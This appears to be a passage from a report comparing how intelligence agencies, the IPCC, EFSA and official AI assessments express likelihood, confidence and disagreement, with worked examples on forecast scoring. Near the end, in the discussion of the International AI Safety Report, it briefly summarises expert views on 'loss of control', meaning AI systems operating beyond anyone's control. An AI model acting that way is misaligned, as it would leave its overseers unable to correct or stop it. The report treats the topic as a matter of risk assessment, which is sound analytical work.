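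Analysts should note the causes of their uncertainty and explain how far a judgment depends on assumptions. If it depends heavily on one, they should state that assumption and explain what would follow if it were wrong. Where appropriate, they should also name indicators that would change the judgment. In the power-grid case, one might be an AI model's first successful attack on a defended replica of a grid. Analysts should also assess plausible alternatives, explain how a judgment differs from earlier ones, and tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies. They must not avoid a difficult judgment to reduce the risk of being wrong.

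There is no public sign that ODNI changed these rules in 2025 or 2026. Amendments in 2022 and 2023 covered analysts' training and an ombudsman's role but did not change the scale. ODNI's own list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included Directive 203 in 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' list of the same name records changes to several other directives in 2025 but none to Directive 203. But it omits the 2022 and 2023 amendments, so it could have missed another small change.

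Analysts may not follow the rules closely. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst estimates that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments he wrote or edited used the directive's framework. He proposes four broader bands that analysts would find easier to apply. His estimate is one person's recollection, but compliance is also hard to check systematically. The editorial *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty* describes a study in which Marcoci and colleagues tested whether reviewers could apply the American standards consistently. Single reviewers were unreliable, and dependable ratings required groups of three or more.

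### What does "moderate confidence" mean?

ODNI defines "likely" in percentages but does not define "high", "moderate" or "low" confidence. Directive 203 lists factors that confidence may depend on, including the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of sources, and the analyst's understanding of the topic. It does not specify how much of each a given level requires.

The National Intelligence University researchers found that the agencies used different criteria for confidence. All gave most weight to the quality of sources, but some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance that an adversary was deceiving them. Many analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. Senior readers were confused too, and in 2013 a deputy director of national intelligence ordered analysts to state likelihood and confidence separately in the most important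 products. The 2015 directive extended the rule to all agencies. The researchers said confusion persisted and asked colleagues whether to reinforce, refine or replace confidence levels, or do nothing.

A deeper objection is that the two scales overlap. The researchers call it nonsensical to write "Sylvania almost certainly will invade Freedonia tomorrow. We have low confidence in this judgment," since an analyst with poor evidence has no basis for near-certainty. In *Estimative Language, Then and Now* (2008), the arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis makes a similar complaint about the 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme. He asks how evidence that inspires little confidence can make something probable, and suspects that officials can treat such wording as permission to ignore a judgment they dislike.

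The objection is strongest for extreme probabilities. Near the middle of the scale, a confidence level adds information that a probability cannot convey. Two analysts may both put the chance of a coup at 40%, one after years of reliable reporting and the other after reading a few newspaper articles. The second analyst's estimate is much more likely to change next week, and a minister who can delay the decision would want to know that.

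*From Outside View to Intelligence Estimate* (Jackisch, 2026), a proposal from the methodology lab of the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, defines the role of confidence more precisely. The analyst starts with a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in comparable past cases, and then makes a separate estimate from the details of the case. The level of confidence determines how far the final figure moves from the base rate towards that estimate. If 10% of comparable crises led to a coup and the analyst's own estimate is 70%, the final figure would stay near 10% with low confidence and be closer to 70% with high confidence. An analyst following this method could not be almost certain of a rare event on poor evidence. However, the method needs a suitable set of past cases, and a reader who sees only the final probability cannot tell how well supported it is.

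### The British yardstick

Britain's Defence Intelligence developed a probability scale in the early 2000s. The whole British intelligence assessment community now uses an updated version, including in threat assessments about AI. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets analytical standards across government, maintains the scale. The College of Policing's *Delivering effective analysis* gives two reasons for using it: readers may misunderstand a vague term, and someone who quotes the term in another document may misrepresent it, by accident or on purpose.

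The British scale has gaps between its bands. For example, "unlikely" ends at about 35% and "realistic possibility" begins at about 40%. Defence Intelligence (2023) explains that the scale is not continuous "to avoid a false impression of accuracy". If one band ended at 37% and the next began there, readers might think analysts could tell 36% from 38%. With a gap, an analyst whose estimate is 37% presumably chooses the nearer term, and readers see only a rough range. But this leaves some probabilities without a term. The most awkward gap is between just under 50% and about 55%, because an analyst who thinks the chances are exactly even cannot say so with the yardstick.

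British analysts express likelihood in words for similar reasons. According to PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), numbers could make judgments seem too precise, because most judgments do not rest on quantitative data. PHIA chose its terms and ranges to match an average reader's understanding as closely as possible. Kent would have objected to the term "realistic possibility" because he wanted "possibility" used without an adjective, although the British term does have a defined range.

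The two national scales can also confuse allies who read each other's work. A 40% chance is "unlikely" on the US scale and a "realistic possibility" on the UK scale, and the second phrase sounds much more worrying.

British analysts assess confidence in a more structured way. They use a tool to evaluate the information available, the rigour of the analysis, and the complexity and volatility of the subject. They then rate their confidence as high, moderate or low and explain what remains uncertain, what effect that has and, where appropriate, how they could become more confident. PHIA (2025) also says each judgment should contain a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe, so that events can prove it wrong. An analyst following this guidance would write "It is unlikely that an AI-enabled attack will black out a British region before 2029" rather than "AI may threaten the grid".

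### Scoring forecasts

A rulebook can make judgments clearer without making them more accurate. To measure accuracy, researchers often use the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes. If *f* is the forecast probability and *c* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, then

score for one forecast = (*f* − *c*)²

Lower scores are better. An analyst who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

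The rule rewards honesty. Suppose the analyst believes the probability is *p* but reports *f*. The score that the analyst should expect is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

The first term on the right does not depend on the report, and the second is zero only when *f* equals *p*. Therefore, exaggerating for effect or hedging for safety worsens the expected score.

*How to measure metacognition* shows that the average also equals the variability of the outcomes, plus an error for poor calibration, minus a credit for resolution. Resolution, which is close to what intelligence researchers call discrimination, measures how well forecasts separate events that happen from those that do not. Suppose 50 of 100 events happen. An analyst who gives every event a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.25, and a reader can't use the forecasts to see which events are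 more likely. Another analyst gives 90% to 50 of the events, of which 45 happen, and 10% to the rest, of which 5 happen. This analyst is just as well calibrated but gets a better score, 0.09, because the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones.

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) applied measures of this kind to 1,514 forecasts from real Canadian intelligence reports. According to *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Yirka, 2014), the forecasts came from analysts at the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat who covered the Middle East and Africa. Mandel gives an example in an article for Policy Options. The analysts judged it "very unlikely", which they scored as 1 in 10, that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months.

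Mandel and Barnes found that analysts' forecasts were very well calibrated and very good at discriminating between events that happened and events that didn't. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones. The main fault was underconfidence, as forecasts were closer to the middle of the scale than the analysts' discrimination justified, especially on harder questions and those that mattered more for policy.

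This is encouraging, but it comes from one part of one country's service, and Barnes used to work at the secretariat. Some questions were probably easy, since countries seldom start wars in any given six months. The study also concerned forecasts, and good forecasts do not guarantee good judgments about hidden facts in the present, such as the one behind the worst error about Iraq in 2002.

### What rounding to words costs

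*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) found that rounding numerical probabilities to coarser values that matched common verbal scales consistently made forecasts less accurate. The study used 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament sponsored by American intelligence, and the scales included the one recommended to American analysts. The loss of accuracy did not depend on extreme probabilities or short time horizons. Defenders of verbal scales often argue that precise numbers add only noise, but if that were true, rounding would not have reduced accuracy.

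Barbara Mellers, one of the authors, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that concerns about false precision can be real, but that using too few categories discards the beliefs of the most accurate forecasters. Her point counts against the proposal for four broad bands, at least where analysts can make finer distinctions, but it doesn't address the complaint that analysts ignore the seven bands they already have.

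The loss on a single forecast is usually small. Suppose readers interpret "unlikely" in the American scale as 32.5%, the middle of its range. If the analyst's well-founded estimate was 22% or 44%, the formula above puts the expected loss at only 0.01, compared with the 0.25 that someone scores by always answering 50%. But a small difference in score can matter a lot for a decision. A £1 billion precaution that would prevent a £3 billion loss is worth buying if the chance of the loss exceeds one in three. A minister who knew the number would decline at 22% and buy at 44%, but a minister told only that the loss was "unlikely" could not distinguish the two cases.

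This may not fully apply to working analysts. Tournament questions had clear answers within a limited time, and participants knew that the organisers would score their forecasts. An analyst with little evidence, no feedback and a vaguely worded question may be unable to make the fine distinctions between probabilities that verbal terms would lose. Friedman and colleagues suggest adding numbers to verbal descriptions, which would let readers keep the familiar terms.

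Analysts may still object to stating likelihood in numbers. Dhami (2018), in *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, reports Barnes's observation that Canadian analysts found numbers hard to calculate, feared giving a false sense of precision, and worried that others would use the numbers to evaluate their performance. The Canadian analysts had little reason to worry about evaluation, since their scores showed that they knew more than their cautious forecasts implied.

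## How do scientific assessment bodies grade their findings?

Scientific panels usually have far more published evidence than intelligence analysts do, but its quality varies widely. One IPCC chapter may have to combine satellite records, computer models and interviews with farmers, and state how far governments can rely on the result. The IPCC grades the evidence for a finding separately from the finding's probability. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on risks in food, asks its experts to combine as many of their doubts as they can into a single probability.

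### The IPCC's two scales

The IPCC has three working groups, which cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts, and ways to limit it. In the 2007 assessment, each group graded its findings differently. According to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2017), the physical science group mostly used likelihood, the impacts group combined likelihood with confidence, and the group on limiting climate change described only evidence and agreement. The 2010 guidance by Mastrandrea and colleagues gave all three groups one procedure, which they used in the 2013–14 and 2021–22 assessments.

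Authors first rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They give the most weight to good evidence of several independent kinds. They also rate agreement as low, medium or high.

Authors use the ratings for evidence and agreement to choose a level of confidence, from very low to very high. More of either should raise confidence, but there is no formula, and two teams with the same ratings may choose different levels. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors report only the two ratings.

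Authors add a likelihood term only if they can support a probability with statistics, models or a structured survey of experts. If they barely understand what drives a quantity, they describe the evidence and agreement. If they know that it will rise but not by how much, they can usually give a confidence level. If they can give a range, they should try to state the probability that it contains the true value, and if they can work out a full probability distribution, they should publish it.

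Authors should state a probability for an event only when they have high or very high confidence in that probability, and they may then omit the confidence level. A "very likely" with no confidence level therefore implies that the authors think the evidence is good, but only readers who know the rule will see this.

| IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
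| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors may also use "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%). Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer numbers to any of these terms when there is enough information, and tell authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they do not know how likely something is.

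The guidance also covers how a team reaches its judgments. Groups tend to converge on a view and become too sure of it, so Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that each author write down their own assessment before the discussion. Each chapter should contain a "traceable account" of how the authors got from the evidence to the grade. When one finding depends on another, authors should grade them separately. For instance, they might doubt that an ice sheet will collapse but be almost certain that the sea would rise if it did.

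A grade also depends on how authors word the finding. *The concept of risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (Reisinger, Howden and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two invented statements. Authors may have high confidence that "further warming will increase risks" to some system, but less confidence that the risks become high at a particular temperature. Authors can therefore raise their confidence by making a less specific claim. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against findings so general that they lose their substance, but a reader who sees only "high confidence" cannot tell whether a more useful claim would have received a lower grade.

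### One finding from evidence to summary

The IPCC's judgment about a possible collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation illustrates the procedure. These ocean currents carry warm water north and help keep north-western Europe mild. In 2013 the IPCC called a collapse before 2100 "very unlikely". The oceans chapter of its 2021 report examined a newer generation of climate models. The models projected that the currents would weaken, but none showed an abrupt collapse this century. Simply counting model runs would have put the probability close to zero.

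The chapter did not do that, because the models shared a weakness. They left out meltwater from the Greenland ice sheet, which could slow the currents, and a recent study had suggested that even small changes in fresh water could trigger a collapse. The chapter therefore dropped the likelihood term and expressed "medium confidence" that no abrupt collapse would occur before 2100. The summary for policymakers repeats this judgment and expresses high confidence that the currents will weaken, but low confidence in how much.

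The new wording reflected the weakness of the models but was less useful for some decisions. "Very unlikely" meant that the chance of a collapse was at most 10%. "Medium confidence" that it will not happen sets no such limit, since Mastrandrea and colleagues say that confidence should not be interpreted as a probability. A government deciding how much to spend on preparing for a collapse would still want to know whether the assessors thought the chance was nearer 2% or 20%.

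### EFSA's single probability

Under guidance that EFSA published in 2018, its experts start by defining the question so precisely that someone could, at least in principle, find out the true answer. For example, they would ask "Do toddlers consume more than 5 milligrams of this additive a day on average?" rather than "Is this additive safe?" They then list the sources of uncertainty in their data and methods. Finally, they have to try to judge how much all of these together could change the answer, using calculation, expert judgment or both, and express the result as a probability or a range of probabilities.

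EFSA's experts account for weak evidence in the probability itself, so EFSA does not need a separate scale for confidence. A panel that knows little can give a wide range, such as 30% to 80%. Experts must also list any uncertainty they could not include in the probability and explain what they assumed about it. They should not call such an uncertainty "unlikely" to matter, because that would imply a probability they do not have. If they cannot give even a rough probability for the question as a whole, they should report that they cannot reach a conclusion.

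This would take too long for every routine assessment, so EFSA allows shortcuts. Toxicologists commonly divide a dose that appears harmless in animals by 100, to allow for differences between species and between people. When a standard procedure already includes such a margin, EFSA's experts only need to look for unusual uncertainties.

EFSA's 2023 reassessment of bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics and can linings, shows how a probability can change a safety limit. The panel started from a dose of 8.2 nanograms per kilogram of body weight per day, derived from effects on the immune system of mice. It then estimated a 57% to 73% probability that the chemical had some other effect on health at a lower dose, so it doubled its safety factor from 25 to 50. Dividing 8.2 by 50 gives about 0.16, which the panel rounded to a daily limit of 0.2 nanograms per kilogram.

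Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment proposed a limit of 200 nanograms, a thousand times as high as EFSA's. The two bodies disagreed about which effects in animals matter for human health and how to analyse them. EFSA's probability could not reflect this dispute, because it came from EFSA's own reading of the studies. Stating a probability makes a panel's reasoning easier to check, but readers also need to know when another qualified body has reached a very different answer.

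### Overlapping and separate bands

EFSA borrowed most of its likelihood terms from the IPCC but changed the ranges so that they no longer overlap. The table compares both scales with those of the intelligence agencies.

| Scale | "Unlikely" | "Likely" | How the bands fit together |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | 0–33% | 66–100% | Narrower bands lie inside wider ones |
| EFSA | 10–33% | 66–90% | Separate, without gaps |
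| American intelligence (ICD 203) | 20–45% | 55–80% | Separate, without gaps |
| British intelligence yardstick (approximate) | 25–35% | 55–75% | Separate, with gaps |

On the IPCC scale, "likely" means only that the probability is at least 66%, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". On the other three scales, the word also has an upper limit. When an American analyst calls an event likely, readers can infer that the analyst does not think it 95% probable, which they could not infer from an IPCC report.

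Overlapping bands suit authors who can support a minimum probability but not a maximum. In 2013 the IPCC projected that under its highest emissions scenario the world would warm by 2.6°C to 4.8°C by the end of the century, compared with 1986–2005. That range covered 90% of the model results, but the IPCC called it only "likely", to allow for errors that the models might share. On EFSA's scale, "likely" would also have meant that the probability was no higher than 90%, which the IPCC had no evidence for. The drawback of overlapping bands is that the same word can mean 67% or 99%, and an overcautious author can choose the weaker term without being wrong.

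The scientific scales also differ from the intelligence ones. A 60% chance is "likely" to American and British analysts but "about as likely as not" on the IPCC and EFSA scales. Combining findings can require a weaker term. If two independent findings are each "likely" in the IPCC's sense, the chance that both are true could be as low as 44% (0.66 × 0.66), which is "about as likely as not".

### Do authors apply the scales consistently?

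Disciplines differ in how often they use likelihood terms. In the IPCC's 2018 special report on 1.5°C of warming, 71% of the likelihood terms in the chapters were in just one of the five, which also had 42% of the report's authors from the physical science working group. Some of this variation is reasonable, because physical scientists work more with models that produce probabilities. But authors who worked on two special reports in 2019 also blamed inconsistencies on lack of time and training. Some teams wrote their text first and added the uncertainty terms afterwards, so it is doubtful that the grades shaped what they wrote.

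Summaries also differ from the chapters behind them. In the 2019 special report on the oceans and ice, low-certainty findings were fairly common in the chapters but almost absent from the summary for policymakers. Authors defended this in interviews by saying that space was scarce and that governments wanted to hear what scientists knew. Their choice is understandable, but a minister who reads only the summary will get a poor idea of what remains unknown.

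In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) tested whether IPCC authors share the official definitions. In 2018 they asked IPCC authors what range of probabilities they associated with certain phrases, both alone and in sentences from IPCC reports, such as the earlier judgment that the Atlantic currents were very unlikely to collapse. The table shows how often the IPCC authors' ranges lay inside the official ones.

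| Phrase | Official range | Authors' ranges that lay inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 66–100% | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 66–100% | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 0–10% | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 0–10% | 20% |

These results look worse than they are, partly because the test was strict. An author who took "likely" to mean 60% to 90% failed it, although most of that range is correct. The results for medium confidence are harder to interpret, because the guidance calls for high confidence when authors state the likelihood of an event. Authors gave wider ranges for phrases with medium confidence, with limits closer to 50%, which is sensible when evidence is weaker. Still, if half the ranges for "likely" with high confidence fall outside the definition, readers cannot assume that authors had the definition in mind.

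In the survey, 81% of physical scientists said they followed the guidance always or very frequently, compared with about half of social scientists and engineers. Only 16 physical scientists answered the questions about the guidance, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger. Some respondents thought the scales did not suit their field. One asked, "What is the likelihood that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things?" A probability is not much use for that question because the dispute is over which theory to use and may have no single right answer.

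*Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme, takes this complaint further, arguing that if every key finding needs a grade, knowledge that is hard to grade will seldom become a key finding. Its examples are Indigenous knowledge and social research into what helps or prevents political change. The guidance lets authors describe the evidence without giving a confidence level, but such descriptions have almost vanished from the summaries of recent special reports.

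### Are the terms too cautious?

Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments*, counted 3,191 confidence and likelihood terms in the IPCC's 2013 report on physical science. The average confidence level was medium, and the average likelihood term was "likely" or its opposite, "unlikely". In the summary for policymakers, 59% of the confidence terms were low to medium. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues call this tone remarkably conservative and contrast it with the overwhelming agreement among scientists that people are changing the climate.

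However, the count omits some of the IPCC's firmest conclusions. Mastrandrea and colleagues let authors state a finding as fact, without a qualifier, when the evidence is overwhelming. In the 2013 report, the headline statement that carbon dioxide is the largest driver of climate change has no confidence or likelihood term, so the count leaves it out. The count also weights a detailed claim about one region the same as a claim about the whole planet. The average therefore mainly shows how sure authors were about the questions they chose to grade, many of which were difficult.

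The boundary between a fact and a near-certainty is also a matter of judgment. According to *Uncertainty*, when governments went through the 2021 summary, Germany asked why the authors had described land continuing to warm more than the ocean as "virtually certain" rather than as a fact. The authors replied that natural variability can be large in the near term or at low levels of warming.

Leaving out risks that nobody can quantify is a more serious form of caution. In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. That range excluded rapid changes in ice-sheet flow, which the IPCC could not yet model. It mentioned the exclusion, but an engineer who noticed only the range might have built a sea wall too low. To address this kind of problem, Mastrandrea and colleagues encouraged authors to describe extreme outcomes, in words if necessary.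 In 2021 the IPCC reported, with low confidence, that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 if emissions were very high.

### Confusing confidence with likelihood

In the 2007 assessment, each confidence level had a probability, and "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. Mastrandrea and colleagues removed those numbers, but some authors still treat "very likely" and "very high confidence" as nearly the same. Others treat likelihood as the result of a particular model or analysis, and confidence as their judgment of how far to trust that result.

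In 2019, for example, the IPCC stated that Arctic sea ice had "very likely" decreased since 1979 for every month of the year. Authors who treat the confidence and likelihood scales as interchangeable would mean that they are at least 90% sure of this. Authors who separate the scales would mean that an analysis gave a probability of at least 90%, though they might be more or less sure of the decrease themselves. *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (Dethier, 2023) argues that the IPCC's likelihoods can't all be read as frequencies or all as degrees of belief, the two standard interpretations of probability. Anyone checking the likelihoods against events would first have to work out what each one referred to.

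Authors do not always follow the rule that they should state a likelihood only when confidence is high, though doing so would remove much of this ambiguity. The 2019 special report on the oceans, for example, called a collapse of the Atlantic currents "very unlikely" with medium confidence. Readers could take this to mean that the chance is below 10% but the estimate is uncertain, or that the chance may well be above 10%.

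According to Herrando-Pérez and colleagues, members of the team that wrote the 2010 guidance have suggested replacing confidence levels with five descriptions of scientific understanding: limited, emerging, medium, divergent and robust. Readers who saw "divergent" would know that experts disagree, which they can't tell from "medium confidence". Some philosophers would keep confidence levels but apply them to probability ranges of different widths. For example, authors might have high confidence that a probability lies between 50% and 100%, but only medium confidence that it lies between 80% and 95%. Authors would then have to say what they were confident about, but readers would have more numbers to absorb.

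Nearly all the authors interviewed after the 2019 reports thought the existing system worked reasonably well. The IPCC left the scales unchanged before the 2021–22 assessment to keep it consistent with the previous one. If the meaning of "likely" changed with every report, readers could not tell whether a new grade reflected new evidence. The authors interviewed also wanted clearer instructions, which the IPCC could provide without changing the scales.

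### Plans for the seventh assessment

The IPCC's documents for its seventh assessment suggest that it will add to the 2010 guidance rather than replace it. In *Proposals for Expert Meetings and Workshops for the Seventh Assessment Cycle* (2025), the IPCC's chair proposed a workshop that would consider, among other things, how systematic reviews, which follow explicit rules for finding, selecting and judging studies, could strengthen assessments of uncertainty. He wanted its advice before the authors first met, because changes are harder to apply once work has begun. He hoped to hold the workshop in October 2025, but IPCC (2026) announced it for February 2026.

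The briefing for participants, the IPCC's *Background material* (2026), still refers to the 2010 guidance as the basis for confidence statements. It suggests that more detailed guidance for particular kinds of evidence could supplement the 2010 guidance, and it recommends learning from GRADE, a system that originated in medicine. GRADE's users rate the certainty of a body of evidence by checking for five problems: biased studies, inconsistent results, evidence that addresses the question only indirectly, imprecise estimates, and unpublished studies that might change the conclusion. The briefing favors leaving the grading to people, partly because recent research found that general-purpose language models tend to be overconfident. The IPCC has not endorsed the briefing.

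Miersch, Lamb and colleagues (2026), including Mastrandrea, have drafted guidance of this kind for studies of how well past climate policies worked, in *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*. They criticize IPCC confidence statements for often resting on expert judgment instead of a process others could repeat. They would base the statements on systematic reviews where these exist and suggest intermediate steps where they do not.

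Researchers still make subjective choices in a systematic review when they frame the question, select studies and interpret the results, and some IPCC teams have rejected such reviews in the past for this reason. But a systematic review records those choices, so a critic can change one and check whether the conclusion still holds. That is much harder to do with a confidence level that a team agreed on in a meeting.

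## How do official AI assessments state uncertainty today?

Most bodies that assess AI lack published conventions for stating uncertainty, unlike budget forecasters, intelligence analysts and climate scientists. Their authors often write candidly about uncertainty, but they seldom tell readers all four things needed to judge a finding: how likely it is, how confident they are in it, who disagrees, and what conditions it depends on.

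Five official texts show the range of current practice. Three synthesize research for governments: Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), its second edition by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), and the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The fourth, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, is a threat assessment that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in May 2025. The fifth is an urgent notice that British officials issued in December 2026 about newly discovered weaknesses in cryptography.

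The table compares how official AI assessments state uncertainty. For the two long Safety Reports, it covers the summaries and introductions, which officials are most likely to read, and the 2026 report's chapter on what AI may be able to do by 2030.

| Text | Likelihood | Confidence | Disagreement | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, 2025 | Words without a defined scale | No levels | Ranges of expert opinion, without head counts | Some |
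| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Words without a defined scale, and a few percentages | No levels, but evidence gaps | Some, including a split between two groups of forecasters | Many |
| United Nations, 2026 | No grades | No grades, but a list of areas without confident conclusions | A general disclaimer and some disputes in the literature | Some |
| NCSC, 2025 | Defined terms from the British yardstick | No levels | None | Some |
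| Cryptography notice, 2026 | "Neither imminent nor pervasive" | No levels | None | None |

### What "experts disagree" leaves out

The 2025 International AI Safety Report drew on contributions from 96 experts. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, warned that in many cases it "does not put forward confident views" because scientists had not reached a consensus on the risks of advanced AI. For example, experts' expectations for progress even in the coming months ranged from slow to extremely rapid.

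The report's treatment of "loss of control" shows the strengths and limits of this approach. The term means AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Some experts thought this implausible within the next several years, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest likelihood that deserved attention because the harm could be so severe. Reporting these views separately reveals a dispute that an average would have hidden. But the report does not give the number of experts who held each view, so readers cannot tell an even split from a lone dissenter. It also does not define "implausible", and the difference between 1% and 0.01% is important for a disaster on this scale.

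The disagreement about pace is more useful because it comes with an explanation. Developers had improved AI largely by "scaling", or training models with more data and computing power, and experts disagreed about whether more scaling would overcome the remaining weaknesses. A reader who knows this can watch for evidence that favours one side.

Bengio applied a quality standard to sources but not to findings. The writers accepted work that had not been peer reviewed, and looked for signs of quality such as clearly described methods, fair discussion of objections and acknowledged limitations. This standard determines which studies get into the report, but a study that barely met it can support as firm a sentence as one that met it easily.

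Without grades, readers also struggle to interpret changes between editions. The 2025 edition reported "broad consensus" that existing AI lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control. The 2026 summary states without qualification that current systems lack them, and it omits the three expert views on future likelihood. The evidence may have become stronger, or the drafters may just have wanted a shorter paragraph. Under the IPCC's rules, dropping the qualifier would have meant the evidence was overwhelming.

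### The evidence dilemma

Both editions describe an "evidence dilemma" that officials face because AI can change faster than researchers can study its effects. Officials who act early may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or harmful, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may be too late to prevent damage. Bengio gives the example of students cheating with AI, which went from negligible to widespread within a year.

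The 2025 report covers evidence up to 5 December 2024. Between then and the report's publication in January, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, including a breakthrough in abstract reasoning that many experts, including Bengio, had thought out of reach. Bengio added a note asking readers to keep in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the experts made their risk assessments.

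Bengio describes two kinds of rule that may ease the dilemma. One kind triggers particular safeguards when new evidence of a risk appears, and the other requires developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model. The choice matters most when evidence is slow to arrive, because the first kind lets people keep using the model in the meantime, while the second delays its release.

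Better reporting of partial evidence would also help, since officials rarely need proof before they act. Even an estimate as wide as 5% to 40% for the probability of a grave harm could justify a precaution with few drawbacks and count against one that is worth taking only above 50%. Such a range could therefore be useful even though assessors may object that any number would be a guess.

### Scenarios and forecasts in the 2026 edition

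Bengio and colleagues tried to be more specific in the second edition. They added lists of evidence gaps and distinguished risks with "robust" evidence, such as harm from AI-generated media, from risks whose evidence comes from models, laboratory studies and theory. "Robust" is also the IPCC's top grade for evidence, but Bengio and colleagues don't define it, and they apply it to whole categories of risk rather than to individual findings.

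They also included four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises mostly wealthy countries on economic policy.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do tasks that take people hours, but make unpredictable errors and need substantial human support |
| Progress slows | Work as useful assistants, but have little ability to learn new skills |
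| Progress continues | Complete many digital tasks that take professionals a month, with high-level direction from people |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks and pursue broad goals on their own |

Bengio and colleagues explain what could cause each scenario, which helps officials see which developments to watch. Progress might stall, for instance, if investment fell sharply or larger training runs brought diminishing returns. But they call all four scenarios "plausible" without giving probabilities, and note that experts have little consensus on which is most likely. Nothing in the text supports giving each scenario a one in four chance, though readers might assume that. By July 2026 the United Nations panel had found that improvement in AI had not slowed and might be accelerating. That should make the first scenario less likely, but the two reports don't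 give enough information to tell how much less.

The 2026 edition also contains some numerical forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and experienced forecasters, asked how well AI would do on undergraduate-level problems from FrontierMath, a difficult math test. Experts gave a 50% chance that AI would reach 55% accuracy by 2027 and 75% by 2030. The United Nations panel reported that the best score had reached 88% in 2026. The panel's figure covers the first three of the test's tiers, so the two sets of problems may differ, but progress appears to have been much faster than the experts' middle forecast.

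This does not prove that the forecasters were badly calibrated, because half of all results should come in above a forecast that has a 50% chance of being exceeded. To know whether 88% should have surprised them, readers would need a second figure, such as the score that the forecasters gave only a 5% chance of being exceeded. Bengio and colleagues published only the middle of the distribution, as CBO does with the cost of a bill.

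Another forecast comes closer to giving readers what they need. In a pilot study, participants estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among "superforecasters", who are skilled generalists. On the assumption that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, the estimate rose to 18%, presumably among the superforecasters, since the experts had started higher. The forecast gives readers a likelihood, a disagreement between two identified groups, and a condition that changes the answer, but no measure of confidence beyond the hint in the word "pilot".

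The projection for software tasks has good caveats but no range. Bengio and colleagues report that AI could complete tasks that take people 30 minutes about 80% of the time, and that this length had doubled every seven months. If the trend continued, AI could complete tasks lasting several days by 2030. They warn that an 80% success rate is too low for many workplaces and that the test tasks are tidier than real work. However, the projection depends heavily on the doubling time, which the United Nations panel later put at four to seven months. Starting from 30 minutes at the beginning of 2026, if the length doubles every seven months, it reaches about 58 hours after four years, or a week and a half of full-time work. If it doubles every four months, it reaches about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year.

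The same chapter gives two very different figures for growth in computing power. Its key points suggest that the amount used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030. The main text suggests roughly 3,000-fold growth by 2030 if the current fivefold annual increase continues. The chapter does not explain the difference. The figures may start from different dates, since three years of fivefold growth give 125 (5³) and five years give 3,125 (5⁵).

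In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. That wording suits a safety decision, since a company can sensibly act on a risk it cannot exclude. It is less useful in an assessment. Testers may be unable to rule out a danger whether its probability is 1% or 60%, so a minister learns little from the wording about how large the risk is.

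### The UN panel's "broad consensus"

The UN General Assembly established a panel of 40 experts to assess AI for all member states. The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. Some gaps in that report may reflect the three-month schedule. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to a United Nations press release (2026).

The preliminary report represents "a broad consensus among its members", and no member has to endorse every point. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral" agreement, probably meaning "not unanimous". Such a clause makes it easier for 40 people from different countries and disciplines to sign one document, but readers cannot tell which findings any member rejected. By contrast, in 2002 American intelligence agencies attached their dissents on Iraq to particular judgments.

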